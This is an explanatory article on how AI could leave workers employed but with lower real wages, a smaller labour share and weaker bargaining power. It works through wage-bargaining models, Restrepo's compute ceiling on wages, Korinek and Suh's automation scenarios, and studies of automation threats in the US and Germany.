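# How AI could leave workers employed but worse off: wages, bargaining power and the ownership of returns

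## How workers can lose ground while keeping their jobs

Public debate about artificial intelligence and work mostly concerns how many jobs AI will eliminate, how soon, and what displaced workers will do next. A separate argument is that employment can remain high while work pays less, offers less security and gives workers less influence over employers and governments. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* summarizes this argument: "you get to keep your job, but you'll make less money doing it."

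AI could leave workers worse off without mass layoffs. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) saw little evidence that AI had displaced workers across the US economy, but some evidence that young people now find it harder to enter certain occupations. If this pattern continues, the number of jobs will be a poor guide to whether workers are gaining or losing. Pay and the terms of work will be better guides, and economists had ways of analysing both long before AI became a concern.

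### Four kinds of loss

The most familiar loss is a lower real wage, which is pay adjusted for prices. A worker can get a raise every year and still be able to buy less if prices rise faster.

Workers can grow richer while their share of income falls. The labour share is the part of an economy's income paid for work, as wages and benefits; the rest goes to the owners of firms, land, buildings and machines. It falls when the owners' income grows faster than the workers'. Something like this happened in the United States over the past year. According to the preliminary estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hourly pay and benefits in private business outside farming were 1.0% higher, after inflation, in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the labour share reached its lowest level since the series began in 1947.

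Working conditions can also get worse while pay stays the same. A job's value depends partly on its hours, pace, safety, surveillance, notice of shifts and likelihood of existing next year, none of which appears in the hourly rate. An employer that cuts notice of shifts from two weeks to two days makes the job worse without changing wages. Changes of this kind are hard to judge from outside. In the year to September 2026, the average American's weekly pay kept the same buying power, but the working week became 0.6% longer. The longer week hurt people who wanted the time and helped those who had been short of hours.

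The last kind is a loss of the power to turn down a task, ask for a raise, complain, organise or leave. It is the hardest to observe, because a worker who decides not to ask for a raise leaves no record. Axios suggests that executives' constant talk of replacing people with AI could frighten workers out of asking for more or changing jobs, and notes that the rate at which Americans quit has fallen back to mid-2010s levels. Phil Camporeale, a strategist at JPMorgan Wealth Management, told the outlet that workers in the sectors most exposed to AI are more desperate to keep their jobs and no longer demand the wages they once did. This is one investor's impression, and people quit less for many reasons, but he describes the mechanism well. Workers also have this kind of power outside the workplace, because a government has more reason to listen to people whose work it needs.

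### The basic wage bargain

A simple model of pay, with one worker and one employer, helps to distinguish these losses. The job's output is worth p to the employer, after materials and other costs. Each side has an outside option, which is what it would get if the two failed to agree. The worker's outside option, worth b, might be another job, unemployment benefit or self-employment. The employer's is an empty post, which in the simplest version is worth nothing.

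As long as p is larger than b, both sides can do better by agreeing than by parting. The difference, p − b, is the surplus: what the job produces beyond the outside options of worker and employer together. The worker gets a fraction β of it, a number between zero and one that economists call bargaining power. The wage is then

w = b + β(p − b)

Suppose p is 100, b is 40 and β is 0.5. The surplus is 60, and the worker gets half of it on top of the outside option, so the wage is 40 + 30 = 70. The employer keeps the other 30.

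The formula above is usually derived from Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash. The two sides settle on the wage that maximises (w − b)^β × (p − w)^(1−β), the product of their gains, each weighted by that side's bargaining power. At the maximum, β(p − w) equals (1 − β)(w − b), which rearranges to the formula.

In this model the wage generally differs from what the worker produces. The two would be equal if a worker could quit and immediately find an equally productive job that paid its full worth, because b would then equal p and there would be no surplus to divide. But real workers need time to find a job, may have few employers within reach, and know things about their current work that are useless elsewhere, so there is usually a surplus. Two terms describe how it is divided. A worker rent is the part of pay that exceeds what the worker could earn elsewhere and does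 not reflect scarce skill or unpleasant work. If the 40 in the example is the pay in the next-best job, and that job is neither easier nor less skilled, the worker's rent is 70 − 40, or 30. A wage markdown is the gap between what a worker's extra output is worth to the firm and what the firm pays for it, here 100 − 70, or 30. The rent and the markdown are equal only because β is one half. If β were 0.3, the rent would be 18 and the markdown 42.

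In everyday usage, a worker with a rival job offer has "bargaining power", but in the model the offer raises b and leaves β unchanged. Unemployment insurance also works mainly through b, whereas a union that negotiates for everyone at once can raise β.

The table applies one change at a time to the worked example. Prices are constant, so the wage is also the real wage.

| Case | p | b | β | Wage | Wage as share of output |
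|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 70 | 70% |
| Output becomes more valuable | 160 | 40 | 0.5 | 100 | 62.5% |
| Output becomes less valuable | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 60 | 75% |
| Outside option gets worse | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 60% |
| Worker gets less of the surplus | 100 | 40 | 0.3 | 58 | 58% |
| Outside option gets worse, contract fixes pay | 100 | 20 | – | 70 | 70% |

When output rises to 160, the worker's pay rises by more than 40%, but the worker's share of output falls. When output falls to 80, the worker is poorer but receives a larger share. The worker's outside option and bargaining power stay the same in both cases.

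In the last row, the worker loses only power. A contract holds the wage at 70, so pay, share and conditions stay the same. But the worker would now lose 50 by quitting, up from 30, which makes them more reluctant to refuse anything. When the contract expires, the wage is renegotiated and drops to 60, so workers can lose power before they lose pay.

The table leaves out worse working conditions because the formula has no term for them. A worker who values predictable shifts at 10 and loses them has a job worth 60 instead of 70, even though pay and the worker's share have not changed. If pay and conditions were negotiated together, the worker would demand something in return. But when the employer can change the job without renegotiating the wage, the worker bears the loss at the same pay.

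The job survives in every row because output still exceeds the worker's outside option, so neither side gains by ending the arrangement. When b falls from 40 to 20, the surplus grows from 60 to 80, which gives the employer more reason to keep the worker even though the worker's position has worsened. In an economy of such workers, the unemployment rate would not change in any of these cases.

The model understates how much workers can lose because it treats b as fixed. For most people the outside option is largely a job at another firm, where the same forces are at work. Suppose b is always four-sevenths of the going wage, as it is at the starting point. If β falls to 0.3 at only one firm, b doesn't change and the wage there falls to 58. If the same fall happens at every employer, wages elsewhere drop too, which lowers the outside option, and the wage settles at 50.

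### Low unemployment and falling real pay in 2026

American data from late 2026 explain why the argument has found an audience. Unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Average hourly earnings rose 3.0% over the same year, to $38.10. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, compared that raise with inflation of 3.7% over roughly the same period.

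Average real hourly earnings were 0.5% lower in September 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026). September is the latest month with a yearly figure, because the government shutdown of 2025 stopped the collection of prices that October. Real hourly earnings were flat from September to October 2026. Earlier figures from the Bureau show that they were still growing by 1.2% a year in January and February 2026, but were shrinking by 0.8% in May.

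Low unemployment ordinarily helps workers as the formula suggests. Other jobs are easy to find, so b is high and employers have to pay more to keep people. Unemployment fell in 2026, but hourly pay before inflation grew 3.1% in the year to October, down from 3.9% a year earlier.

Part of the explanation is how the unemployment rate is calculated. It is the number of people without a job who have looked for one in the past four weeks and could take it, as a percentage of everyone working or looking. Someone who stops looking drops out of both figures. The American labour force shrank by about a million over the year while the number of people in work barely changed, so the rate fell because people left the labour force, not because employers hired more. Another 5.5 million people wanted a job in November but didn't count as unemployed, and 4.5 million who wanted full-time work but had only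 part-time hours counted as employed. Economists disagreed sharply about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called it "awesomely strong" and thought the economy was at or near full employment, with employers competing for fewer and fewer available workers. If he is right, pay should soon rise faster.

Workers themselves are less optimistic about their chances of finding another job. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York regularly asks people how likely they would be to find a new job if they lost their current one. The average answer in September 2026 was 45.4%. According to CEIC's *United States Survey of Consumer Expectations*, the series peaked at 63.7% in June 2019 and reached its low of 43.1% in December 2025. *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels* (Derby, 2026) reported that the answers improved in October, although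 expectations of higher unemployment were at their strongest since April 2020. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *Low unemployment, but job worries persist*, also found that hiring had picked up but that looking for work could still be a long struggle. More than a quarter of the unemployed in November had been without a job for at least 27 weeks. However, people surveyed by the New York Fed thought they were somewhat more likely to quit in the coming year than they had on average over the previous twelve months, which suggests that workers were not thoroughly intimidated.

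None of these numbers isolates the effect of AI. Inflation accounts for much of the fall in real pay, and whether pay fell at all depends on the measure. Real hourly compensation, which adds benefits and employers' contributions to wages, was still rising in the third quarter. Averages also hide who lost. In the Coalition on Human Needs' *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*, analysts from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to organised labour, found that real pay had already fallen for low-wage workers in 2025 while middle and high earners still made modest gains. The data do show that low unemployment and falling real hourly pay can coexist in a large economy while AI is spreading through it.

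Researchers dispute whether AI will make that combination last, largely because they disagree about which term of the wage bargain it will change. Some economists expect cheap computing to limit wages, since no employer will pay a person much more than a machine costs for the same result. Others focus on the employer's outside option, since software could fill a post that would otherwise stay empty, or on the disappearance of the well-paid jobs in which workers collect the largest rents. Writers who warn of "gradual disempowerment" extend the argument to politics and expect people to lose influence over the state as their work matters less. Optimists accept that labour's share may fall but expect output to grow so much that wages rise anyway, as in the second row of the table. A long tradition in labour economics, to which the Economic Policy Institute belongs, attributes the division of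 income chiefly to unions, minimum wages and other policies, which governments can change. Barr considers both outcomes possible and thinks much depends on competition among AI firms, education and taxes. The deepest disagreements are over whether human work will stay scarce enough to command a price, and whether workers who have lost bargaining power would still have the political strength to win it back.

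## The case that cheap computing will cap what human work can earn

In the wage bargain formula, p was the value of a worker's output, and it had no upper limit. Some economists expect AI to limit it to the cost of having a computer do the same work. The economy could then grow many times over while pay stayed near that cost. These economists start with tasks rather than whole jobs, because a job usually contains many tasks and machines take them over one at a time.

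### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break down the teaching of economics into recalling theories, preparing slides, lecturing, answering questions, grading problem sets and reading the expressions on students' faces. Software that grades problem sets takes over one of these tasks and leaves the teacher with the rest.

Automating a task has opposing effects on pay. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes three that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo described in 2019. Workers lose the task, which lowers demand for them. Production also becomes more efficient, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. Finally, new tasks appear at which people are better than machines. Suppose software halves the cost of drafting contracts. Lawyers spend less time drafting, but if clients order many more contracts, lawyers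 may work more hours overall because they have more contracts to negotiate.

New tasks protect workers less if AI can do those too. Korinek and Suh argue that new kinds of work mostly recombine old mental operations. Prompt engineering, for instance, consists of defining a goal, writing, reading, judging the result and deciding whether to try again. A machine that could do each of these things could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

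### From two premises to a ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses the task model to ask what people would earn if computers could do every kind of work. Restrepo teaches at Yale and has served on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

His first premise is that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines in economic terms as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute, α. Today α is infinite for work that no amount of compute can do. The premise covers physical work, for which "compute" means both computation and the energy that drives machines, and work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that never tires, is available at any hour and knows the patient perfectly. It might use an enormous amount of compute, but he doubts that patients would still insist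 on a human.

The second premise is that compute, though finite at any moment, keeps growing without limit. The premises together do not imply that computers will do everything, because if a task needs a very large amount of compute (a very large α), that compute may be more useful elsewhere.

Restrepo then asks which work the economy needs in order to grow. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow indefinitely unless people or machines keep doing more of it, or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, moving goods, advancing science and defending the country. All other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

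If only people repaired power lines while computers did everything else, growth in compute would expand everything else, but the size of the workforce would still limit the number of repairs. An additional repair would become more valuable until it was worth more than the compute needed to do it, however much that was. Firms would then gain by moving compute into repairs. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so computers eventually work in all of them. People may keep working alongside them, and some supplementary work may never be worth automating.

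From then on, a worker is interchangeable with a quantity of compute. Take someone whose work would require 50 units. If this person stays at home, 50 units have to come from somewhere else, and the economy loses what they were producing there. The worker therefore adds exactly as much as 50 more units of compute would. Counting everyone this way turns the workforce into a stock of compute, H, which can be added to the actual stock, Q. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. If all work is a bottleneck, output is then

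Y = A(Q + H)

where A is what one unit of compute produces. Supplementary work that only people do adds a further term, which does not grow with compute.

Wages are held down because output is the sum of what compute and workers contribute, so adding compute doesn't raise a worker's contribution. By contrast, as long as people do essential work that machines can't, more machines generally make each worker more valuable, and pay rises. Competitive employers pay workers what they contribute, so someone whose work could be done by 50 units of compute earns 50 × A. Anyone who asked for more would lose the work to a computer. People whose supplementary work nobody automates keep it because they earn less than the compute that could replace them would cost.

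*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) uses a different model, in which a person with the same knowledge as the AI earns the rental price of compute if the AI can work on its own. If AI can only assist people, pay is no longer tied to that price. The least knowledgeable workers then gain from AI, although total output is lower than with autonomous AI.

### How labour's share shrinks at constant pay

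Suppose A is 1 and the whole workforce does work that would otherwise take 100 units of compute, so that H = 100.

| Compute (Q) | Output (Y) | Total wages | Income from compute | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

Across the rows, output grows fiftyfold, but everyone still has a job and nobody's wage changes. The entire increase goes to the owners of compute, whoever they are. Higher output also reduced the worker's share in the simple wage bargain, but there it raised the wage.

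Restrepo's rough figures put the real economy well short of the first row. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers together, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If H were the combined computing power of the world's roughly eight billion human brains, compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold to bring labour's share down to half. It grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and the early 2020s, and at that pace the halfway point would be roughly 25 to 40 years away. Better algorithms could bring it closer by reducing the compute each task needs. Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, at which point labour's share would be practically zero.

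### Why comparative advantage does not remove the ceiling

A common reply to fears of automation is the principle of comparative advantage, developed by the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Total output is highest when everyone does what they are best at relative to the other things they could do, so even someone who is worse at everything has useful work. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024, reposted 2026), applies this principle to AI. Suppose a gigaflop of compute could provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for medicine would waste $1,000. The human should therefore see the patient, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

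*On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that comparative advantage determines which tasks workers do but does not set their pay. A worker can have a comparative advantage in something that pays too little to live on. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their number in Europe has fallen by about 90% since 1890.

Restrepo answers that, with enough compute, AI is like a large country trading with a small one in Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods. At least one country specializes completely, but the other need not. The large country makes both goods, and its own costs determine their relative price. In Smith's example, firms would keep putting compute into engineering until one more gigaflop there was worth less than $1,000, and would then start using compute for medicine. From then on, an hour of the human doctor's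 time would be worth a fifth of a gigaflop, whatever a gigaflop cost.

Smith expects the price of a gigaflop to keep rising. He argues that a society made rich by AI would spend its wealth on something, so the best uses of AI would keep getting more valuable and compute would stay too valuable to use for the worst ones. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute instead settles at A, because compute expands all the bottlenecks together and none stays scarce enough to keep pushing up the price of compute. In both accounts, human pay depends on what else the compute could do. In the repost, Smith stresses that the optimistic outcome requires limits on AI that don't apply to people, and he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that humans need.

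### Whether pay falls or only labour's share

A ceiling on wages need not make workers poorer than they were before AGI. Restrepo finds that total wages, and therefore average wages, end up at least as high as before, provided compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. The reasoning is that if 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, then with constant returns they would make 1% of the old output. The rest of the economy would lose output equal to their current pay. If what they made in the zone were worth more than that pay, moving would raise total output. But competitive markets already produce as much as possible, so the workers' current pay must be at least as high as before.

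The argument weakens if production also needs land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with AI for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise. But that sum can rise while wages fall, so a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

A more serious limitation is that Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all, rather than with today's economy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), commenting on his work in *Discussion*, think it unclear whether workers would gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation. They note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

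Korinek and Suh show how large such a fall could be. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do them. As technology advances, a frontier moves up this ranking. Machines or people can do the tasks below it, but only people can do those above it. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another in the model (the elasticity of substitution is below one), so a shortage of any task holds back the rest. As the frontier advances, wages first rise, because abundant capital takes over tasks and output grows. Then they fall, because the same number of workers crowd into fewer tasks. In one illustration with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%, even though some tasks still require people.

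Investment pushes wages up, since more capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. The outcome depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, as the finite computing power of the brain suggests, machines eventually become able to do every task, and wages collapse no matter how much people save. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and wages can rise forever as long as automation is slow enough. With the numbers Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formula implies that machines must take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks a year. Wages in this model grow fastest when the rate is 9%, and more slowly when automation is either slower or faster than that.

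| Korinek and Suh's scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks become automatable each year, without end | Rise about 2% a year, roughly in step with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

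The starting values of these simulations imply an initial wage of about 1.4 units of output. After the collapse, it is 0.5, almost two-thirds lower. This is compatible with Restrepo's result, because the wage in Korinek and Suh's model would also be 0.5 if machines could do nothing. Full automation removes what workers had gained from being scarce and necessary as the stock of machines grew, and Restrepo's guarantee does not cover that gain.

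Averages also don't show which workers lose. If a lack of compute limits automation, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually out of each automated task, with total wages rising throughout. If compute is plentiful but the necessary algorithms are missing, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay, while those whose tasks can't yet be automated earn large temporary premiums. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, likens these premiums to pay in the American building trades, where workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, 32% more than on other sites.

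The ceiling on wages can also rise. When Restrepo lets AI do scientific research, each unit of compute becomes more productive over time, and wages grow because pay follows the value of compute. If A were 3 in the last row of the worked example, total wages would be 300 instead of 100, and labour's share would still be 1%. Korinek and Suh also find that automated research can raise wages again after a collapse. Restrepo ends by remarking that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed." In his model, workers' pay may well rise in the long run, but they lose their share of income and their importance to the economy.

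### Doubts about the limit

This result depends on AI being able to do all bottleneck work. If even one bottleneck still needed people, then by Restrepo's definition the value of an extra hour of that work, and of the people who did it, would rise without limit as the rest of the economy grew. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking AI's work as such a bottleneck. Even if AI did 99% of a process, the remaining 1% of human oversight would hold back growth.

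Physical work might also protect labour's share of income, because perception and movement, which people find easy, take far more computation than logic or mathematics (Bara 2025, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*). If an essential physical task could never be automated, labour's share would settle above zero. If automating it only took a very large amount of compute, the share would still fall to zero as compute grew, but later. In Bara's numerical example, computers take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, and labour receives half of all income in between. That half follows directly from an assumption about how much physical work matters to output. The dates mean little, because Bara sets the whole world's compute against the hours of only half a million full-time workers.

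Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since spectators pay to see a human struggle. Society could also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of it could keep wages growing. But the more a human task pays, the more someone stands to gain by automating it. Nottingham suggests in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that this incentive could erode labour's share even if there were no limit to how complex human tasks could become.

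The discussants also question the assumption of constant returns to scale. Rare minerals could limit growth even if AI did all the work, and people shift their spending towards things like health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. But scarce materials would not necessarily help workers. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years and then decline, even though some tasks always remain for people.

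Even if the limit exists, the economy may take a long time to reach it. Thompson and colleagues report that yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Graphics chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have made up for some of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. The discussants also cite an analysis of computer vision in which hiring people remains worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year.

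One piece of their evidence is out of date. In 2025 the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, was 16%, against a human average of 62%, but later models have scored well above 16%. That weakens the case that AI will lack the ability. Their point about cost still holds, because a firm replaces a worker only when the machine is cheaper.

Restrepo's assumption of competitive markets is also open to doubt. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, compare competing AI suppliers with a monopolist. In their model, AI can replace only some workers, such as translators and routine coders. These workers stay employed, but their pay falls with the price of AI even as total output rises. The wages of doctors and teachers, whom AI helps but doesn't replace, grow in line with output, and the engineers who build AI do better still. A monopolist charges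 more for AI, which slows its adoption and reduces the fall in pay. The higher price also leaves the economy smaller than under competition, and the monopolist takes part of the gains.

The cost of compute sets the most that a replaceable worker can earn, but employers who face little competition for staff can pay less than that. Thompson and colleagues add that if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, workers might no longer receive what their work contributes. Restrepo's model excludes wage markdowns (pay below what work contributes) and worker rents (pay above what workers could earn elsewhere), so in the model AI can reduce pay only by changing what work is worth.

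## The case that the option to automate weakens workers in wage bargaining

When workers and employers bargain over pay, AI can lower wages without changing the value of human work, because it gives employers an alternative to the worker. An employer that could replace a worker with software loses less if pay talks fail, so it can hold out for a lower wage even if it never buys the software.

Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School gave Quartz (2026) a hypothetical example. A junior associate at a law firm could once demand 20% of billings. Now the associate bills more but takes 10%, "because if you demand anything more, there's AI." The associate's pay falls unless AI at least doubles their billings.

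### A bargain in which the employer has a fallback

The basic wage bargain assumed that an empty post was worth nothing to the employer. Suppose instead that the firm could automate the post and make a profit of f. The surplus is now p − f − b, and the wage becomes

w = b + β(p − f − b)

The table starts from the earlier example and keeps β at 0.5.

| Case | p | f | b | Surplus | Wage | Firm's part |
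|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| AI only helps the worker | 120 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| AI could also fill the post | 120 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Other employers gain the same option | 120 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 65 |

In the third row, the worker produces a fifth more than before AI but earns a seventh less, while the firm gets twice as much. The firm keeps the worker and leaves the software unused because the job produces 120, whereas the two sides would get only 80 between them if they separated. The worker's pay falls even though the fraction β hasn't changed. Economists who write that the threat of automation reduces workers' "bargaining power" usually mean the phrase in its everyday sense, rather than a change in β.

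If b stays the same, the wage falls when f rises by more than p. AI therefore raises pay if it raises p, by assisting the worker, more than it raises f, by becoming a better substitute. In the example, the wage falls towards 40, the worker's outside option, as f approaches 80. The firm prefers to automate only when f exceeds 80, so the worker loses all pay above the outside option before losing the job.

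Under the formula, bargaining can also push pay below the ceiling set by the cost of compute. If software could produce the same 120 at a cost of 80, f would be 40 and the firm would never pay a person more than 80. The worker would get 60, halfway between that ceiling and the outside option.

In the last row, b falls because rival employers have the same software and offer less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another way this can happen, in which displaced workers compete for jobs and pull wages down. It cites research from more than a dozen countries in which pay is lower where unemployment is higher. Lower wages also make automation less profitable, which partly limits the fall. In the table, the surplus from keeping the worker grows from 40 to 50 when b falls.

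### Leduc and Liu's choice between hiring and automating

The example takes f as given. In *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, Leduc and Liu (2023), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, derive it from firms' decisions. They use a search-and-matching model, in which employers and job seekers need time to find each other, so vacancies and unemployment exist at the same time.

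At the start of each quarter, a firm with an unfilled post learns what automating it would cost, an amount that varies at random from firm to firm. If the cost is less than the value of an automated post minus the value of keeping the vacancy open, the firm buys the equipment and withdraws the vacancy for good. Otherwise it advertises, with a 71% chance of finding someone that quarter. When it finds a worker, the two bargain and split the surplus equally. A post that is still unfilled carries over to the next quarter, when the firm may automate it after all.

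If wage bargaining fails, the employer still has a vacancy that it might automate later, and the value of that vacancy depends on how likely automation is. Under Leduc and Liu's estimates, the probability is about 10% a quarter, or 38% a year.

This fallback matters only if posts are scarce. In the standard version of the model, firms keep opening posts until an empty one is worth nothing. An employer then gives up nothing by hiring, because it can always open another post and automate that one. Leduc and Liu make new posts costly to create, so an empty one keeps some value. In practice, the scarce thing might be a client, a shop site or a place on a project. A firm's threat to automate is weaker if it can profitably use both the worker and the software.

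A boom normally strengthens workers by raising b. In the model, it also raises f by strengthening the threat of automation, because a machine's output becomes more valuable while its running costs stay the same. Pay still tends to grow, but by less than productivity. After one kind of shock, in which firms place more value on future profits, real wages dip for a while even as unemployment falls. The effect is smaller if the machines need skilled operators, because the operators' pay also rises in a boom.

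Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data on unemployment, vacancies, real wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. To see what the threat contributed, they then held the probability of automation constant. In this version, vacancies per unemployed person fluctuated 31% less, and the correlation between wage growth and productivity growth was 10% higher. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.3 did not reproduce the effect of the threat. With a lower β and no threat, labour's share rises at first in a boom, whereas with the threat it falls.

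Labour's share of American income fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (Leduc and Liu, 2019) attributes roughly half of this decline to automation. It estimates that the share would have been about 59.5% at the end of 2018 if automation had stayed at its long-run average. In that case, wages would also have risen more and productivity less. But automation raised employment in the model, because firms open more posts when they know a machine can fill them if nobody suitable applies.

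That estimate depends heavily on the model, which later changed. In Leduc and Liu (2020), *Robots or Workers?*, machines were perfect substitutes for people. Removing automation from that model cut fluctuations in vacancies per unemployed person, relative to fluctuations in wages, by more than three-quarters. In the 2023 version, machines are imperfect substitutes, and holding the automation threat constant cuts the same ratio by 36%. The two exercises aren't identical, but the gap between their results is large enough that the estimate for labour's share could also have been quite different.

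The model also has a different purpose, which is to explain why American unemployment swings so much over the business cycle while wages barely move. Leduc and Liu's data end four years before the release of ChatGPT, and they measure automation mainly by investment in computers and other information equipment. When they distinguish workers by skill, machines replace less skilled workers and need more skilled workers to run them. Generative AI can do a good deal of skilled office work, so the same mechanism may apply but hurt different workers.

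### Evidence from before generative AI

A threat to automate is hard to observe if nobody carries it out, so researchers have looked for lower pay in places where automation was more feasible, whether or not it had happened.

Leduc and Liu compared American industries as computers became cheaper. Industries whose tasks were easier to automate gained more vacancies, as the model predicts, and their real wages fell relative to those in other industries. The wage result is fragile. A 1% increase in their measure of the automation threat went with a 0.35% increase in vacancies but an immediate fall in wages of only 0.002%, although that effect would build up over time. When they controlled for union membership, the estimated fall was larger but no longer statistically significant.

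In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) combined the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, with an index of how easily each occupation could be automated. According to Leduc and Liu, the survey data came from 2013 and the index from the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. Workers in more automatable occupations earned less than otherwise similar workers, and experience in the occupation raised their pay by less. Arnoud concludes that automation could have a large effect on pay even if few firms adopt it. But occupations that are easy to automate may also be easy to learn or to move abroad, and controlling for workers' recorded characteristics can't entirely rule out these explanations for the lower pay.

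*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) measures employers' power more directly, by estimating wage markdowns at German manufacturing plants between 1997 and 2018. The markdown is the value of a worker's extra output divided by the wage. It averaged 1.27, so workers received about 79 cents of each extra euro they produced. The paper then tests whether markdowns grew faster in districts more exposed to industrial robots. Exposure depends on the mix of local industries, so it also covers workers whose own employers had no robots. Only about 7% of manufacturing plants used robots in 2018.

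Local wages might influence how many robots German firms buy, so Byambasuren uses robot installations in six other European countries to isolate the part of German exposure that came from advances in the technology. Across Germany, the effect on markdowns was practically zero. Among routine workers in East German districts with low union coverage, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised the markdown by about 0.05. For a worker with the average markdown for routine work, this would reduce their share of an extra euro from about 77 cents to 75. Where union coverage was high, the effect was about a tenth as large and not statistically significant.

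The East German finding makes sense, since workers there have fewer employers to choose from and are reluctant to move west. But it is one clear result among twelve groups, defined by region, union coverage and type of work, which is weaker evidence than a clear result for all workers would be. Byambasuren also mentions a study of French manufacturing in which information technology had little to do with workers' bargaining power.

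The American and German studies appear to disagree about unions. Arnoud found that the threat of automation lowered pay more where unions were stronger, while Byambasuren found larger markdowns where they were weaker. Both could be right. Under the wage formula, when AI raises p by 20 and f by 40, the wage falls by 10 if β is 0.5 but by only 6 if β is 0.3, so workers who had won a larger part of the surplus have more to lose. But unions can also reduce f by making replacement slow or expensive. German works councils, which represent employees inside the firm, have a say in day-to-day management, and earlier research on Germany found that robots displaced more workers where union coverage was low.

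Unions can't keep pay above p − f (80 in the example) for long, because above that level the firm does better by automating. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a pattern that may reflect this limit. Employment of young Americans in exposed occupations, relative to older workers and other occupations, fell by about six percentage points more where union density was above the median. Firms that cannot lower pay may be leaving posts unfilled, but the study treats the difference as purely descriptive and cannot identify bargaining as the cause.

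### How believable the threat has to be

A firm that is unlikely to succeed in automating a post has a weak fallback. Suppose automation would bring in 40 if it worked and nothing if it failed. With a 25% chance of success, f is only 10 and the wage is 75, which is more than before AI. The worker earns less than before AI only if the chance of success exceeds 50%. To use this fallback, an employer must also be able to wait while it installs the system and tolerate the system's mistakes.

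Some employers can replace people. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found firms substituting AI for labour and put the cost saving at a factor of 20 to 25. It adds that overall demand for workers could still rise, for instance because firms need people to deploy and maintain AI systems.

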